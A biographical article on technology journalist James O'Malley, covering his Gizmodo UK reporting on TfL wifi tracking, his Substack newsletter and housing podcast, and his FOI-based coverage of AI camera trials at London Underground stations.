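# James O'Malley: technology journalist, former editor of Gizmodo UK and author of Odds and Ends of History

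## Early career: podcasting, technology magazines and Gizmodo UK

James O'Malley is a British freelance journalist who writes about technology, politics and public policy. He used to edit Gizmodo UK, the British edition of an American technology site, and now writes Odds and Ends of History, a newsletter on Substack (a platform where writers publish newsletters and sell subscriptions to readers). Someone who follows AI policy is most likely to come across him through his reporting on AI cameras in stations, or through his opinions on copyright and large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He based the camera stories on Freedom of Information (FOI) requests, which under UK law oblige a public body to release recorded information unless an exemption applies. He was using FOI requests to find out about phones on the Tube well before he used them to find out about AI.

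Most of the evidence for the years before the newsletter comes from bylines and author profiles. A byline is good evidence of a date, a subject and an outlet, but it doesn't show why a writer took a job and is very weak evidence that anyone acted on the article. Profiles are weaker evidence because they are short and mostly undated, and writers often supply their own.

O'Malley's profile on Live Science, a science news site, describes him as a "freelance technology writer and data wrangler" who has a master's degree in International Relations and enjoys coding. His HuffPost profile also lists the degree, but neither profile gives the university or the year.

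### The Pod Delusion

The earliest dated record of O'Malley's work is The Pod Delusion, a weekly audio news magazine that HuffPost listed as covering politics, science and culture from a "skeptical-rationalist perspective". Sceptics here are people who campaign for scientific evidence and against things like homeopathy. *The Pod Delusion* (February 2010), a listener's blog post, describes four or five reports a week by O'Malley or one of "his many co-conspirators", with something rude about homeopathy in most episodes and plenty of coverage of sceptic events in London. That week O'Malley had reported from the British Humanist Association's Darwin Lecture and interviewed Richard Dawkins. The blogger also liked an item in episode 17 about ITV's retreat from regional broadcasting. For a weekly show to have reached episode 17 by then, it must have started in 2009.

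*The Pod Delusion* was open about its politics. Its summary on Digital Podcast advertises commentary from a "secular, rationalist, skeptical, somewhat lefty-liberal, sort of perspective". Episodes ran into 2014, by which time other contributors were doing many of the interviews. The next episode listed is from 2019.

O'Malley brought the podcast back in 2019. TuneIn lists a one-minute trailer on 31 July, with an appeal for listeners to fund the show through regular payments on Patreon. The first new episode followed on 5 September, and 18 full episodes, each about 34 to 66 minutes long, had appeared by 23 January 2020, where the list ends. In most of them O'Malley interviewed experts, including a pollster on why the election polls had been right, a trade expert on how trade deals work, and an open-standards specialist on whether Twitter could become an open protocol. One episode covered volunteers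 who maintained election infrastructure, work that was presented as the government's responsibility. Another, after the London Bridge attack, featured two narwhal scientists on whether a tusk makes a good weapon. The episodes barely covered AI. The clearest example is the last one listed, an interview with a software engineer whose algorithm added colour to black-and-white photographs.

### TechRadar and the gadget press

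O'Malley's paid work started with articles written for search engines to find, with titles like "Top 10 iPhone cases 2013". In *Substacking on Substack*, an essay about going independent, he recalled that the fee was £40 and the aim was to reach the word count and move on to the next article.

By October 2015 he was writing news for TechRadar, a consumer technology site. The earliest bylines in his author listing there date from 12 October, when he had five stories published, including pieces on a new gaming laptop, a mystery OnePlus handset and Ed Sheeran's streaming figures. He had another five published on 11 November. These were short items about companies' actual or rumoured announcements. He also covered gadgets in features for the magazine T3, including a list of ten that should not be "smart".

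O'Malley's TechRadar pieces became longer and less frequent during 2016. They included features on the use of voter data in election campaigns, the decline of Yahoo, the survival of teletext and the ways someone might break the internet. An early story that touched on machine learning, published in March, was about scientists who wanted volunteers to help train a deep learning algorithm to detect an irregular heartbeat.

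O'Malley began covering AI as a subject in its own right in January 2018, when TechRadar ran an "AI Week" in association with the phone brand Honor. He wrote at least four pieces for it in four days, including a guide to ten AI breakthroughs and an article on whether people would ever make friends with robots. TechRadar also lists an article from 20 January, just after the run, in which he asked whether the latest AI products were as intelligent as the companies selling them claimed.

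The most substantial of the AI Week pieces is TechRadar's *Captcha if you can*, on the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. O'Malley argued that the people solving them had been working for Google. Recaptcha, one of the most popular systems, was developed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2007, and Google bought it in 2009. Early versions showed the user two words. O'Malley supposed that the system already had the answer to one and used it as the real test, while the other came from a scanned page and still needed transcribing. Users couldn't tell which was which, so they had to try to get both right, and when several of them agreed on the unknown word, the system could accept their answer. By 2011, users had worked through the whole Google Books archive and 13 million *New York Times* articles in this way.

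In 2012 Google added door numbers and signs from Street View to the puzzles, and from 2014 it used the puzzles to train image recognition. An image recognition model learns to find cats from many pictures that people have labelled as cats, and through Recaptcha hundreds of millions of people did this labelling for Google for free. O'Malley recognised that this gave Google a commercial advantage, because more labelled data meant better products and competitors had no equivalent supply.

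O'Malley also points out in the article that if the clicks teach machines to recognise shopfronts, machines can pass the test. He describes a proof of concept by a developer, Francis Kim, who used 40 lines of JavaScript to send Recaptcha's pictures to a rival recognition service, Clarifai, and click on the matches. O'Malley is less precise when he suggests that TensorFlow could beat the Captcha that trains it, because TensorFlow is Google's software library for building models, not a trained image-recognition model. The error doesn't undermine his main account, and the article is a good popular explanation of where training data comes from, written almost five years before ChatGPT made the question a political one.

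### Gizmodo UK and the Tube phone-tracking story

Future Publishing, which already published TechRadar and T3, set up Gizmodo UK in partnership with Gawker Media, the American owner of Gizmodo, as GamesIndustry.biz's *Future and Gawker partner on Gizmodo UK* reported at the time. Kat Hannaford was the launch editor. When Matt Hill later became editor, the site had more than 1.6 million monthly users, and he praised its "informed but irreverent" take on technology, according to InPublishing's *Future's Technology Group announces new editors for Gizmodo UK and T3*.

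No reliable source gives the date O'Malley became editor of Gizmodo UK, but he had left the post by about late 2018. Tom Pritchard, the editor when the site closed, wrote that he had taken over "nearly two years" before. According to GameRevolution's *Kotaku UK and Gizmodo UK shutting down* (2020), the site launched in September 2011 and was to close on 9 September 2020, after Future decided not to renew the licence and the rights went back to G/O Media, by then the owner of the American site. TechRadar lists only three pieces by O'Malley in 2017, which may be because he was busy editing another publication, though this is a guess.

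His best-known story for the site is about Transport for London (TfL), the public body that runs the Underground and London's buses. TfL announced in *WiFi trial to help give customers better journeys* (2016) that it would collect "de-personalised" wifi data at 54 Underground stations for four weeks from 21 November 2016. Passengers touch a ticket or an Oyster card, London's travel smartcard, at the start and end of a journey, so TfL knew where people got on and off but had to guess the route in between. A phone with its wifi switched on gives off a signal carrying an identifier even when it does not join a network. Hotspots in the stations could log that identifier, and the order in which they picked it up showed the passenger's route.

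Gizmodo UK obtained the results through the Freedom of Information Act and published them in February 2017. The site's pages are gone and most of the coverage credits only "Gizmodo", but O'Malley identified himself as the reporter years later. In *It's crazy how much Transport for London can learn about us*, he wrote that "back in 2017, I broke the story", and linked to an archived copy. In a footnote, he complained about the "infuriating decision" to take Gizmodo UK offline when it closed, which is also why the record of his editorship is so thin.

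TfL's wifi tracking showed that the most popular route between Liverpool Street and Victoria involved a change at Oxford Circus, ahead of the direct but slower Circle line, as Highways Magazine's *TfL wifi tracking results revealed* reported from the Gizmodo article. TfL could also follow people within a station, and a heat map of Euston showed that the southbound Victoria line platform was the busiest. ShortList's *TFL has been tracking you on the tube* listed TfL's intended uses for the data, which included matching trains and staff to demand, planning evacuations, and pricing advertising space by how many people walk past it. Mobility Lab's *Phone-tracking pilot for London's Tube riders yields new rider data* (2017) quoted a passage from the original article suggesting that full-time tracking could also tell passengers, in real time, which stations were crowded.

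TfL had told the public about the wifi tracking trial, as Londonist's *TfL has been watching you* pointed out while recommending Gizmodo's report to its readers, though the story was still relevant to people who worry about surveillance. One of the documents O'Malley obtained described focus groups on the public's attitude to tracking. As he later summarised it, people accepted wifi tracking fairly well because they understood its purpose and could opt out by turning wifi off, but they were much less comfortable with TfL taking data directly from the mobile networks.

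A researcher who had earlier collected similar data through the Tube Star app wrote in *Crowdsourcing in the London Underground with Wifi Data* (2017) that many of the behaviours in the Gizmodo piece matched those in his own smaller sample, and that TfL's coverage was probably much better.

TfL published its official report that September, nearly seven months after Gizmodo UK. TfL's *Pilot shows how WiFi data can improve Tube journeys* (2017) led with the finding that passengers took 18 different routes between King's Cross St Pancras and Waterloo. Gizmodo UK also covered this and interviewed TfL's chief data officer, Lauren Sager Weinstein, who traced the idea back to her analysis of Oyster data from 2005. The long extract in London Reconnections' *Underground Wifi Tracking* has no byline, so it is unclear whether the interview is O'Malley's. In 2019 TfL announced permanent tracking from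 8 July, using wifi beacons at 260 stations. Daily Research News' *London Underground to Track Passenger Movements Using WiFi* (2019) gave the size of the original pilot as 5.6 million devices.

O'Malley's story let the public see the results more than six months early, and Londonist, ShortList, a highways trade magazine and a transport research group in Virginia all picked it up. TfL had said before the trial began that it might use the data more widely if the trial worked, and there is no sign that the press coverage affected that decision. O'Malley has never made much of the story. In the same piece, he wrote that he is "not really a scoop-getting journalist" and is more the sort who talks to some experts and reports that they agree it is complicated.

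### Freelance work to 2022

After Gizmodo UK, O'Malley wrote for more outlets. His profile at Inverse, an American science and technology site, lists The Spectator, Politico EU, PC Pro, Wired, The Telegraph and the New Statesman. For Inverse he wrote mainly about space, including orbital junk, delays to SpaceX's Starship rocket and a company that wanted to build a cryogenic fuel station in orbit. His features for ITPro, a site for people who work in corporate technology, covered staff revolts at large technology companies, Covid passports, Britain's "right to repair" law, state-backed cyber attacks and the use of Linux on Mars. He kept writing for TechRadar until at least October 2022. One of his opinion pieces there, from March 2019, is relevant to his later views about AI and copyright. According to its headline and summary, he argued that the EU's new Copyright Directive would make the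 biggest technology companies even harder to beat.

O'Malley argued most directly about government in The Spectator, a conservative-leaning political weekly. His author page there lists columns on Huawei's part in Britain's 5G network, whether to ban TikTok, defending against drones, and Chinese surveillance. These subjects suit a technology writer with a degree in International Relations.

His May 2020 column on the NHS contact-tracing app is the strongest of those that can be checked against events. The government had just begun a trial of the app on the Isle of Wight. The app made each phone broadcast an anonymous ID over Bluetooth and record the IDs of phones nearby, so that the health service could warn people who had met someone who later fell ill. In *Why the NHS contact tracing app could be dead on arrival*, O'Malley argued that phones would prevent this, because Apple's and Google's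 operating systems quietly close apps that seem idle, to save memory and battery. A closed app can't broadcast its ID or record others. Some kinds of app are exempt, such as those that receive internet calls or respond to a change of location, but these exemptions did not seem to be open to NHSX, the NHS unit behind the app, which had already promised not to use location data.

Apple and Google had offered a way round this. In their decentralised design, an infected person could choose to upload an ID, and every phone would regularly download the list of infected IDs and check for matches itself. The companies would build the system into their software, so it would not depend on an app staying active, and no government would hold a database of who had met whom. O'Malley suggested that Britain had turned the design down because it was short of tests. With too few tests to confirm cases, the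 system had to rely on people reporting their own symptoms, and a central server could filter out false reports in a way that individual phones could not.

O'Malley acknowledged that NHSX might have found a workaround. He asked the Department of Health, whose spokesperson said the app would work in the background but did not say how. By the autumn the government had launched a replacement, and in *Will the NHS Covid app really make a difference?* O'Malley described the original centralised approach as "fatally flawed". He also had reservations about the new app. It had more than ten million downloads, but owners of older phones could install it but not use its contact tracing, which was the main reason to have it.

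At the end of July 2020, O'Malley wrote about the large technology companies in The Spectator Australia's *Why we can't just break up Big Tech* (2020). The heads of Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple had just appeared before the US Congress, where the committee chair, David Cicilline, accused their platforms of shaking down small businesses and acting like a "private government". "He isn't wrong," O'Malley wrote, but as the title indicates, he rejected the simplest remedy, breaking the companies up. His piece on the Copyright Directive a year earlier had also combined a dislike of the platforms' power with a suspicion that the proposed fix would not reduce it.

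None of this work gave him a secure living. O'Malley said he would have an idea, pitch it to an editor and hope, then start again when the editor changed jobs. Budgets kept shrinking. He was the regular technology columnist for *Reader's Digest* UK until the money ran out, which he learned when he saw his editor posting about needing a new job. His last two invoices went unpaid. He made up some of the lost income by ghost-writing copy for corporate websites, which he called boring and a way of selling out a bit. After ChatGPT arrived, he could not see why clients who only wanted to fill space on a website would keep paying him.

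## Odds and Ends of History: the newsletter, the podcast and the present role

O'Malley already had a newsletter when ChatGPT threatened his corporate copywriting. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 386 issues of *Odds and Ends of History* by mid-2026 and estimates that it began in about 2020, though a directory's estimate is weak evidence for a founding date. O'Malley's own account starts in 2023, when he tried to turn a hobby into a large part of his living. Reletter's entry also names two other authors, Liz Lutgendorff and David Landon Cole, and gives the slogan as "Why that thing you retweeted is probably wrong."

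### Going paid

In August 2023 O'Malley asked his readers to promise to pay if he started charging. Substack lets writers collect these pledges before they launch a paid tier. In *Odds and Ends #3* he told readers he was "tantalisingly close" to the numbers adding up, and invited them to "become an O'Malleyist". He planned a long essay every Tuesday and, for paying subscribers, a round-up of links and short opinions every Thursday.

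O'Malley introduced paid subscriptions about a month later. Over a hundred people signed up for them within the first week or so, and a year later he wrote that the number had kept growing, though he gave no total.

He made the change partly because his freelance income was dwindling and partly because he wanted to be noticed. He said he had been in "a bit of an intellectual and professional rut", writing articles that hardly anyone in political debate picked up. In a footnote he admitted that, for someone as "brain-poisoned by Twitter" as he was, attention felt almost as important as money.

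O'Malley explained why he chose Substack in *I was radicalised by trying to buy a house*, a 2026 interview with the local news outlet Kent Current. He said people would read one post on an old-fashioned blog and never come back. On Substack they can leave an email address, get everything he publishes afterwards, and pay with very few clicks when they hit a paywall. Substack also lets writers take their mailing lists elsewhere, which mattered to O'Malley because Twitter was his main way of finding readers and he didn't want to depend on one company again.

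The essays are typically 2,000 to 3,000 words long and come out about once a week. Some are free, while others stop after a few paragraphs unless the reader pays. The round-up works the same way. In *Odds and Ends #63*, O'Malley (2025) promised items on drones in Ukraine, electric vehicles, the spread of AI cameras and why the Democrats lost, then put the paywall just before the links. Number 98 had appeared by about June 2026, so the round-up has come out roughly once a fortnight since number 63.

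The newsletter is mostly about politics, technology and public policy, but O'Malley writes about whatever he likes. Essays from 2025 and early 2026 covered Sunday trading laws, the recovery of the Universal Credit benefits system, lorry queues at the Channel, how Labour could appeal to gamers, and whether to reboot *Back to the Future*.

A year after he began charging for it, the newsletter paid for about two days a week of his time, and he spent the rest on other clients. In 2026 he told Kent Current that "amazingly it does pay its way", which doesn't necessarily mean it is his whole income.

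### Working for subscribers

O'Malley's most obvious gain was freedom from editors. He has listed pieces he thinks they would have refused, including one arguing that the British government should buy Twitter and another picking a fight with the New Statesman, a magazine he had written for. He could also keep writing about postcode data, the subject of a long campaign, for as long as he wanted.

O'Malley thinks the money improves his work too. A magazine pays the same fee however long a writer spends on an article, so the writer is tempted to stop once it is good enough. But on Substack, he saw "a direct correlation between the quality of my writing" and the number of people who signed up after each post.

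His own examples make this look too generous. In the same essay he said that people finally paid to subscribe when he published "something suitably attractive", such as "a piece slagging off the Good Law Project", a British group that campaigns through the courts. Only around half of those subscribers stayed for the long term. A well-aimed attack on a familiar target may be good writing, but he can't tell from sign-ups whether people paid for the writing or the attack.

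Feedback is a related problem. O'Malley noted that his audience was so "heavily self-selected" that an essay on neurodivergence, which he considered obviously controversial, drew no angry responses, and many readers said they agreed. He may have been right, but people who pay for a writer's opinions are a poor sample to test them on, and he no longer has an editor between him and his readers.

O'Malley's income comes from many small payments, which gives him some protection against having to please everyone. He reckoned that only "a truly horrific take" would make large numbers of people cancel at once. He used some of that freedom in *Britain seems to have taken the worst possible position*, a spring 2026 essay on AI and copyright, where he expected some of his readers to be "raging" at his conclusion and acknowledged a "direct vested interest" in people continuing to pay for human work.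 He described his business as a bet that they will pay to hear from "flesh and blood human James O'Malley" in particular.

The schedule is a more routine pressure. If he leaves a week between posts, a few people cancel. But an essay twice as long can take three times as long to write, and he sometimes spends two days on one before losing faith in the idea and scrapping it. The round-up was the obvious way to fill the gap, but at one point he stopped producing it because it was taking almost a full working day.

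*You can't always tell when you're on the right side of history* (March 2024) is a good example of how O'Malley argues about subjects other than AI. In it, he objects to a phrase that campaigners often use against their opponents. He published it on the 59th anniversary of the start of the marches from Selma to Montgomery, in which civil rights campaigners demanded voting rights for Black Americans. O'Malley would like to think he would have joined them, but he then imagines a man with his own demographic characteristics living in 1965, with no idea how things would turn out. That man, he suggests, might have avoided getting involved, or been less sure that the movement was right. If so, O'Malley says, people in 2024 would correctly call him a racist or a coward.

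So a person's confidence in history's approval is weak evidence that they will get it. O'Malley can see why campaigners like the phrase, because it gives them a place in a grand story and makes their opponents look like people future generations will condemn. He calls it a bad argument "both logically, and in terms of its ability to persuade". His thought experiment about 1965 supports the complaint about logic well, but it can't show whether the phrase persuades real audiences. O'Malley kept his discussion of today's moral crusades for paying subscribers.

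He wasn't arguing that all moral views are equally good. The subtitle is "If your cause is right, you don't need to make bad arguments", and he called the belief that people can build a better world one of the newsletter's founding ideas. His best-known cause since then has been physical construction.

### The Abundance Agenda and YIMBY Pod

O'Malley argued for more building well before he had a podcast about it. In the August 2023 round-up, he admitted to a "tragic" hobby of commenting on local news stories in support of new houses. One story, about a discount shop opening in an empty unit in Gillingham, Kent, made him "weirdly sad" because people were celebrating so little. He wanted to revive the high street properly by fitting more homes and people into the area. In the same issue, he favoured replacing gas with nuclear power, which he thought would make electricity prices lower and more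 stable, and argued that Britain could have beautiful train toilets if politicians chose to pay for them.

By 2025 this outlook was called "abundance", the political view that many problems are best addressed by building and producing more, especially housing, energy and transport. In *Listen to The Abundance Agenda*, O'Malley announced a podcast with Martin Robbins, an old friend who also writes a newsletter. He wrote that both had been "radicalised by the concept of 'abundance'". They rejected the idea that decline was inevitable, or that a country had to choose between prosperity and dealing with climate change. They also thought people were too quick to call a policy impossible when it was only difficult.

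My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast YIMBY Pod* reproduces the programme's own notes, which list a trailer on 19 February 2025, a first episode on 10 March and new episodes almost every week after that, mostly 45 minutes to an hour long. Usually each host brings a story, often about something Britain has failed to build, and then they interview a guest.

Some of this work involves reporting. In June 2025 O'Malley visited Old Oak Common, the west London station under construction for the HS2 high-speed railway, and interviewed the director in charge of delivering it. He had just written an essay on why he still believed in HS2. Three weeks later the podcast, whose hosts support the railway, ran an episode called "Why HS2 is a disaster", in which Robbins went through an official review of the project's failures.

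The guests have included the Labour MPs Chris Curtis and Antonia Bance, the former Conservative cabinet minister Simon Clarke, and Claire Coutinho, the Conservatives' energy spokesperson. Others were researchers from the Tony Blair Institute, Labour Together, the Centre for Cities and the right-leaning Centre for Policy Studies. Another guest, Joe Hill of the think tank Reform, explained "everythingism", the habit of giving a policy so many objectives that it becomes slow and inefficient.

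O'Malley and Robbins are open about having a cause. The notes for one episode describe a new think tank that promotes "er, basically the sort of things we like". When the Labour MP Dan Tomlinson came on, they tried, "with limited success", to persuade him that abundance should be the guiding philosophy of Keir Starmer's government. Most of the guests want more building or work for organisations that do, and one was the chief executive of the housebuilder Barratt Redrow. Sam Freedman, who writes about policy, did discuss what the abundance view misses. Still, listeners will learn more about how planning rules stop projects than about the best reasons for keeping those rules. The podcast's longest-running disagreement is between the hosts, over how much AI matters.

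On 12 January 2026 the hosts renamed the podcast YIMBY Pod, after "yes in my back yard", the label for people who support more building, including where they live. O'Malley told Kent Current that the change was "pure cynical marketing", because ordinary people seemed to know what YIMBY meant, while "abundance" hadn't caught on as widely. The hosts had chosen the earlier term with Ezra Klein's then forthcoming book of that name in mind. O'Malley said he was still "very much abundance-pilled".

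In the same interview, O'Malley said he came to these views partly by trying to buy a house and asking why it was so hard. He has since become interested in the rules and processes behind the problem, such as the Treasury's Green Book, which sets out how to decide whether public spending is good value. He gave the example of the Lower Thames Crossing, a planned road tunnel between Kent and Essex. Citing the transport consultant Michael Dnes, he said the government could have passed a law approving the tunnel instead of spending something like £100 million on a planning application that could be challenged at every stage.

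O'Malley, a YIMBY, said he would probably be annoyed if someone proposed a nuclear power station over his back garden, though part of him would think it was cool. But he didn't think he, or local residents as a group, should have "an absolute veto". He argued that if the country needs a power station, it has to go somewhere, and elected politicians are there to make decisions that leave some people worse off. He is a "big sceptic" of citizens' assemblies, which bring members of the public together to deliberate, because he doubts that discussion can make such conflicts go away.

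This is a reasonable case against a veto, but a less complete account of what residents should get instead. People can have a say over the design of a place, or compensation for living near it, without being able to stop it, and much of the practical argument over new building is about such arrangements.

### The London Assembly and current work

On 28 January 2026, O'Malley appeared before the Planning and Regeneration Committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor of London. The committee was discussing two proposed new towns in London, one at Crews Hill and Chase Park with up to 21,000 homes and one at Thamesmead Waterfront with 15,000. London Assembly's *How will new towns deliver the housing Londoners' need?* (2026) listed him as "Freelance Journalist and Podcaster", on a panel with a former deputy chief executive of the corporation that developed Milton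 Keynes and the founder of a French think tank. He had published an essay the previous summer on the lessons of Ebbsfleet, a new town in Kent, for future new towns, which may be why the committee wanted him.

He talked about it in the 2 February episode of the podcast. The notes in My Podcast Data describe it as "his big day grandstanding" and say that a spider almost thwarted him.

The committee drew on that day's evidence in the London Assembly's *New Towns for London*, published in July 2026. Committee members disagreed about building on the green belt, the protected land around the city, so they took no position on the two sites. They did recommend that the Mayor insist on public transport from the day residents move in, and on designing the towns "in a meaningful way with current and future residents". That gives residents a bigger part in the process than O'Malley's remarks to Kent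 Current would suggest, but not a veto.

The report also contains evidence on the problem he described. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 52 per cent of Londoners supported building settlements the size of new towns somewhere in the UK, but only 38 per cent supported them in their own area, and 39 per cent opposed them there. In May, after local elections changed its leadership, Enfield Council withdrew its support for Crews Hill and Chase Park. The Mayor and the government indicated they meant to go ahead anyway.

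The clearest description of O'Malley's present work is still the one he gave Kent Current. The interview was friendly, as he had once written for the site and its founder had been on his podcast, but that hardly matters for basic facts about his job. He called himself a journalist and writer, or a "Professional Opinion Haver", and said he mainly worked on the newsletter and the podcast. He had no other roles, paid or unpaid, apart from occasional freelance work. He had just finished a large freelance project and said he would be "very happy to have the conversation" with anyone who wanted to pay him for another. There is no sign that he had taken a staff job or joined a think tank by December 2026.

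## Reporting from public records: AI in stations and government technology

O'Malley began reporting on AI in public services with a story other journalists had already covered. In late 2023 the press reported that TfL had used AI to detect fare dodgers at Willesden Green, a Tube station in north-west London. Fare evasion was costing TfL more than £130 million a year, according to Time Out's *AI is being used to catch fare dodgers on the London Underground* (2023), and TfL planned a further trial. O'Malley thought the coverage offered only "vague nods to how the software works". He obtained internal TfL documents through FOI, as he had for the phone-tracking story at Gizmodo UK, and published a much fuller account in February 2024. Long extracts from it appear in skybrian's *Transport for London's AI Tube station experiment*, a post on the discussion site Tildes.

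That May he wrote about Network Rail, which runs Britain's main-line rail infrastructure, and published a post on an earlier TfL experiment at Blackhorse Road. He described both Tube trials again for The House, a magazine about Westminster politics.

### The ticket gates at Blackhorse Road

Both trials depended on image recognition, the same kind of software that Recaptcha's puzzles helped to train. As O'Malley explained in *Test tube*, his article for The House, this software estimates the probability that a picture contains, say, a coffee cup. Someone then has to choose how high that probability must be before the system reacts. A low threshold produces false alarms, and a high one causes the system to miss things.

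Blackhorse Road is a commuter station near the northern end of the Victoria line, with seven ticket gates. Most passengers enter the station in the morning and leave it in the evening. Staff can change the direction of the gates to match, but the documents suggested that they didn't do so very often. In *This TfL AI experiment reveals how Tube station capacity could be increased*, O'Malley described how TfL, the transport technology company Cubic and the University of Portsmouth tried to get software to control the gates better.

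Cameras made by Xovis tracked each person in the ticket hall, recording which way they walked and how long they queued. The university helped work out mathematically when a queue justified switching a gate's direction, and Cubic's system made the decision. Only one gate could switch automatically. For another four, the system sent a request to a tablet for staff to accept or decline. As far as O'Malley could tell, the two extra-wide gates stayed under manual control throughout.

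The live test lasted just under two weeks. TfL then fed the data into a simulation in which software controlled all the gates. In the simulation, about 30% more passengers got through, and queuing times fell by either 75.6% or 89.63%, depending on which queuing model TfL used. Nobody observed these gains at the station. Passengers would still spend about 24% of the original time queuing under the first model, more than double the roughly 10% under the second.

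O'Malley told his readers that the figures came from a simulation and described the technology as an incremental gain. But he also argued that rolling it out would give the Tube "more capacity", and one reader objected that quicker ticket barriers don't do that. A line's capacity depends on its escalators, platforms and trains.

O'Malley's own article partly supports the reader. The cameras also monitored the top of the escalators, and eleven times in two weeks the system alerted staff to close all the gates because the area was too busy. O'Malley took the alerts as a sign of why throughput matters, but at those moments the gates weren't the bottleneck, and letting people through them faster would have made the crowding worse. Automatic gates might well save passengers time, but the case that they would let the network carry more people is weak.

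TfL told O'Malley that it had "not progressed the project further" since 2019. He didn't know why, but guessed that the reasons were money and the pandemic.

### Willesden Green

The second trial ran from October 2022 to the end of September 2023 and was much more ambitious. TfL connected the station's CCTV cameras, which were about 20 years old, to software that sent alerts to supervisors on a desktop computer or an iPad. Supervisors looked at the image and marked each alert as valid or invalid. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, a partly redacted internal report, is the fullest record of the trial ("PoC" means proof of concept).

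O'Malley wrote that the system could reportedly spot up to 77 "use cases", of which TfL tried 11. According to TfL's report, the 77 were possible uses listed while designing the trial. TfL rated 33 of them as medium or high priority and settled on 11. The report doesn't show that the software could do all 77. The 11 were broad headings that covered 30 separate triggers, including vaping, wet floors and animals on the track.

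The software needed examples of what to look for, so staff spent many days acting them out. In one simulation, an employee walked down the stairs and fell over, and the box the software had drawn around them turned from green to red. A police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun around the station outside operating hours. O'Malley pointed out that no real weapons incident happened during the trial, so the detector could not be checked against one.

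TfL counted its own simulations in the totals, so the figures below aren't a count of real incidents.

| Trigger | Alerts | What TfL found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fare evasion | Over 26,000 | Parents and children set it off until TfL adjusted it |
| Unauthorised access | Just over 7,000 | Detected train drivers whenever they emptied a train |
| Standing over the yellow line | 2,194 | Staff made many more announcements |
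| Sitting on a bench for over ten minutes | 1,953 | Meant to prompt staff to check on the person |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 | Couldn't tell e-scooters from children's scooters, so TfL switched it off |
| Arms raised | 66 | No reported workplace violence to test it on |
| Wheelchairs | 59 | Let staff help, as the station has no step-free access |

TfL had wanted to detect aggression but couldn't, partly because of the training data required. It used the "arms raised" trigger instead, because people often raise their arms in violent situations. They also raise them for other reasons, so there were false alarms. O'Malley called the trigger a "clever workaround" and liked the idea that staff who couldn't reach their radios could raise their arms and assume help was coming.

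That was optimistic, because the alert went to a supervisor, who then had to notice it and call for help. Supervisors used the system voluntarily, and TfL recorded that they acknowledged 63% of alerts about crime and anti-social behaviour. TfL had given staff another possible way to call for help, but it hadn't solved the problem of recognising aggression.

The safety alerts have a similar problem. In the original post, O'Malley described the 2,194 yellow-line alerts as "a lot of little incremental safety nudges", but the number of alerts doesn't show how many nudges there were. Some of the alerts may have been simulations, and staff acknowledged only 36% of the alerts in the safeguarding group. That figure doesn't measure how often staff acted, because a supervisor could have made an announcement without touching the iPad.

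Fare evasion produced well over half of the 44,000 alerts in the trial. The software looked for people who jumped over the gates, crawled under them, pushed them open or followed someone else through. The number of adults going through with children spiked at school travel times, so TfL ignored tailgaters shorter than the gate. It didn't send fare evasion alerts to station staff, because of concerns about violence if staff confronted people.

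O'Malley wrote that the data would help TfL's revenue team "build cases against evaders". This was the plan, but it relied on station staff seeing repeat offenders and reporting them, and TfL received too few reports in the time available to build any cases.

### The surveillance objection

WIRED also reported on the trial in February 2024, apparently from similar documents, under the headline "London Underground Is Testing Real-Time AI Surveillance Tools to Spot Crime". O'Malley gave much more space to wheelchairs, litter and people who might need help. That was reasonable, because the project started in a TfL group trying to reduce customer injuries. But if most of the alerts were about fare evasion, WIRED's emphasis on enforcement was fair too.

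The privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch repeated its advocacy officer Madeleine Stone's comments on the trial in *London Underground uses AI to monitor commuters' behaviour in a new trail* (2024). Stone argued that making AI monitoring normal at transport hubs was "a slippery slope towards a surveillance state", and wanted more transparency and public consultation.

O'Malley accepted much of this. He wrote that there was no technological reason why such cameras couldn't recognise faces or pick out political symbols, and that Londoners can hardly avoid the Tube. But he replied that the technology is "neutral", unlike what people do with the data, and he thought it was so useful that some future role for it seemed inevitable.

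If the technology is neutral, only the rules about its use can protect people, and at Willesden Green the rules changed during the trial. At the start, TfL promised to blur every face and keep images for 14 days. When it extended the trial after six months, it unblurred the faces of suspected fare evaders and asked for a way to keep images of repeat offenders for longer. TfL updated its data protection assessment first, and had ruled out facial recognition from the beginning. Still, the change is a small example of what Stone was worried about, and O'Malley's article for The House doesn't mention it.

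### Network Rail and what TfL did next

In *Here's how Network Rail is using that crazy AI camera tech*, O'Malley (2024) presented his next set of FOI documents as "a sequel of sorts". Network Rail had tested or was testing AI cameras and other sensors at eight large stations: Liverpool Street, Glasgow, Leeds, Manchester Piccadilly, King's Cross, Waterloo, Euston and Reading. It had also tried them at two small stations, Marsden in Yorkshire and Dawlish in Devon. He kept the details for paying subscribers.

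Network Rail was ahead of TfL. Virgin Media O2 showed TfL what it had built for Network Rail in February 2021, which led to the Willesden Green project. TfL learned from Network Rail's trials that a big central station was difficult to work in and that new cameras were very expensive, so it picked a smaller station and used its existing cameras.

TfL told The House that it was considering a second phase and that any wider roll-out would depend on a full consultation. By January 2025 it was concentrating on platform safety. ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* reported a trial at Custom House, on the Docklands Light Railway, where software scanned the track for people or objects and ignored trains. TfL hoped to start similar trials elsewhere later that year. There is no sign that it has installed the full Willesden Green system at other stations.

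The police have brought facial recognition to the Underground, in a project separate from TfL's. The system compares the faces of people walking past with a list of people the police are looking for. British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* announced a first deployment at Victoria on 11 August 2026 and extended the trial to November. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by the end of September the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The deployment supports O'Malley's warning that nothing technical stood in the way, but the results so far fit poorly with his expectation that AI cameras would obviously be useful.

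### The Postcode Address File

O'Malley's writing on government technology relies less on FOI documents and more on argument. His longest campaign is about the Postcode Address File (PAF), the UK's master list of addresses, which Royal Mail owns and charges people to access. In *Here's the plan to actually liberate the Postcode Address File* (2024), O'Malley put the cost at around £6,000 a year for someone who wants to build an app with it. He calls this an "innovation tax", because people have to pay before they know whether their idea works.

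A new house gets its address in stages. The council assigns the street address and Royal Mail the postcode. GeoPlace, a company owned jointly by the mapping agency Ordnance Survey and the body representing local councils, assigns a unique property number. The property numbers have been free for anyone to download since 2020, but they are little use without the addresses. To match numbers to addresses, a software developer has to pay Royal Mail or buy a product that includes its data.

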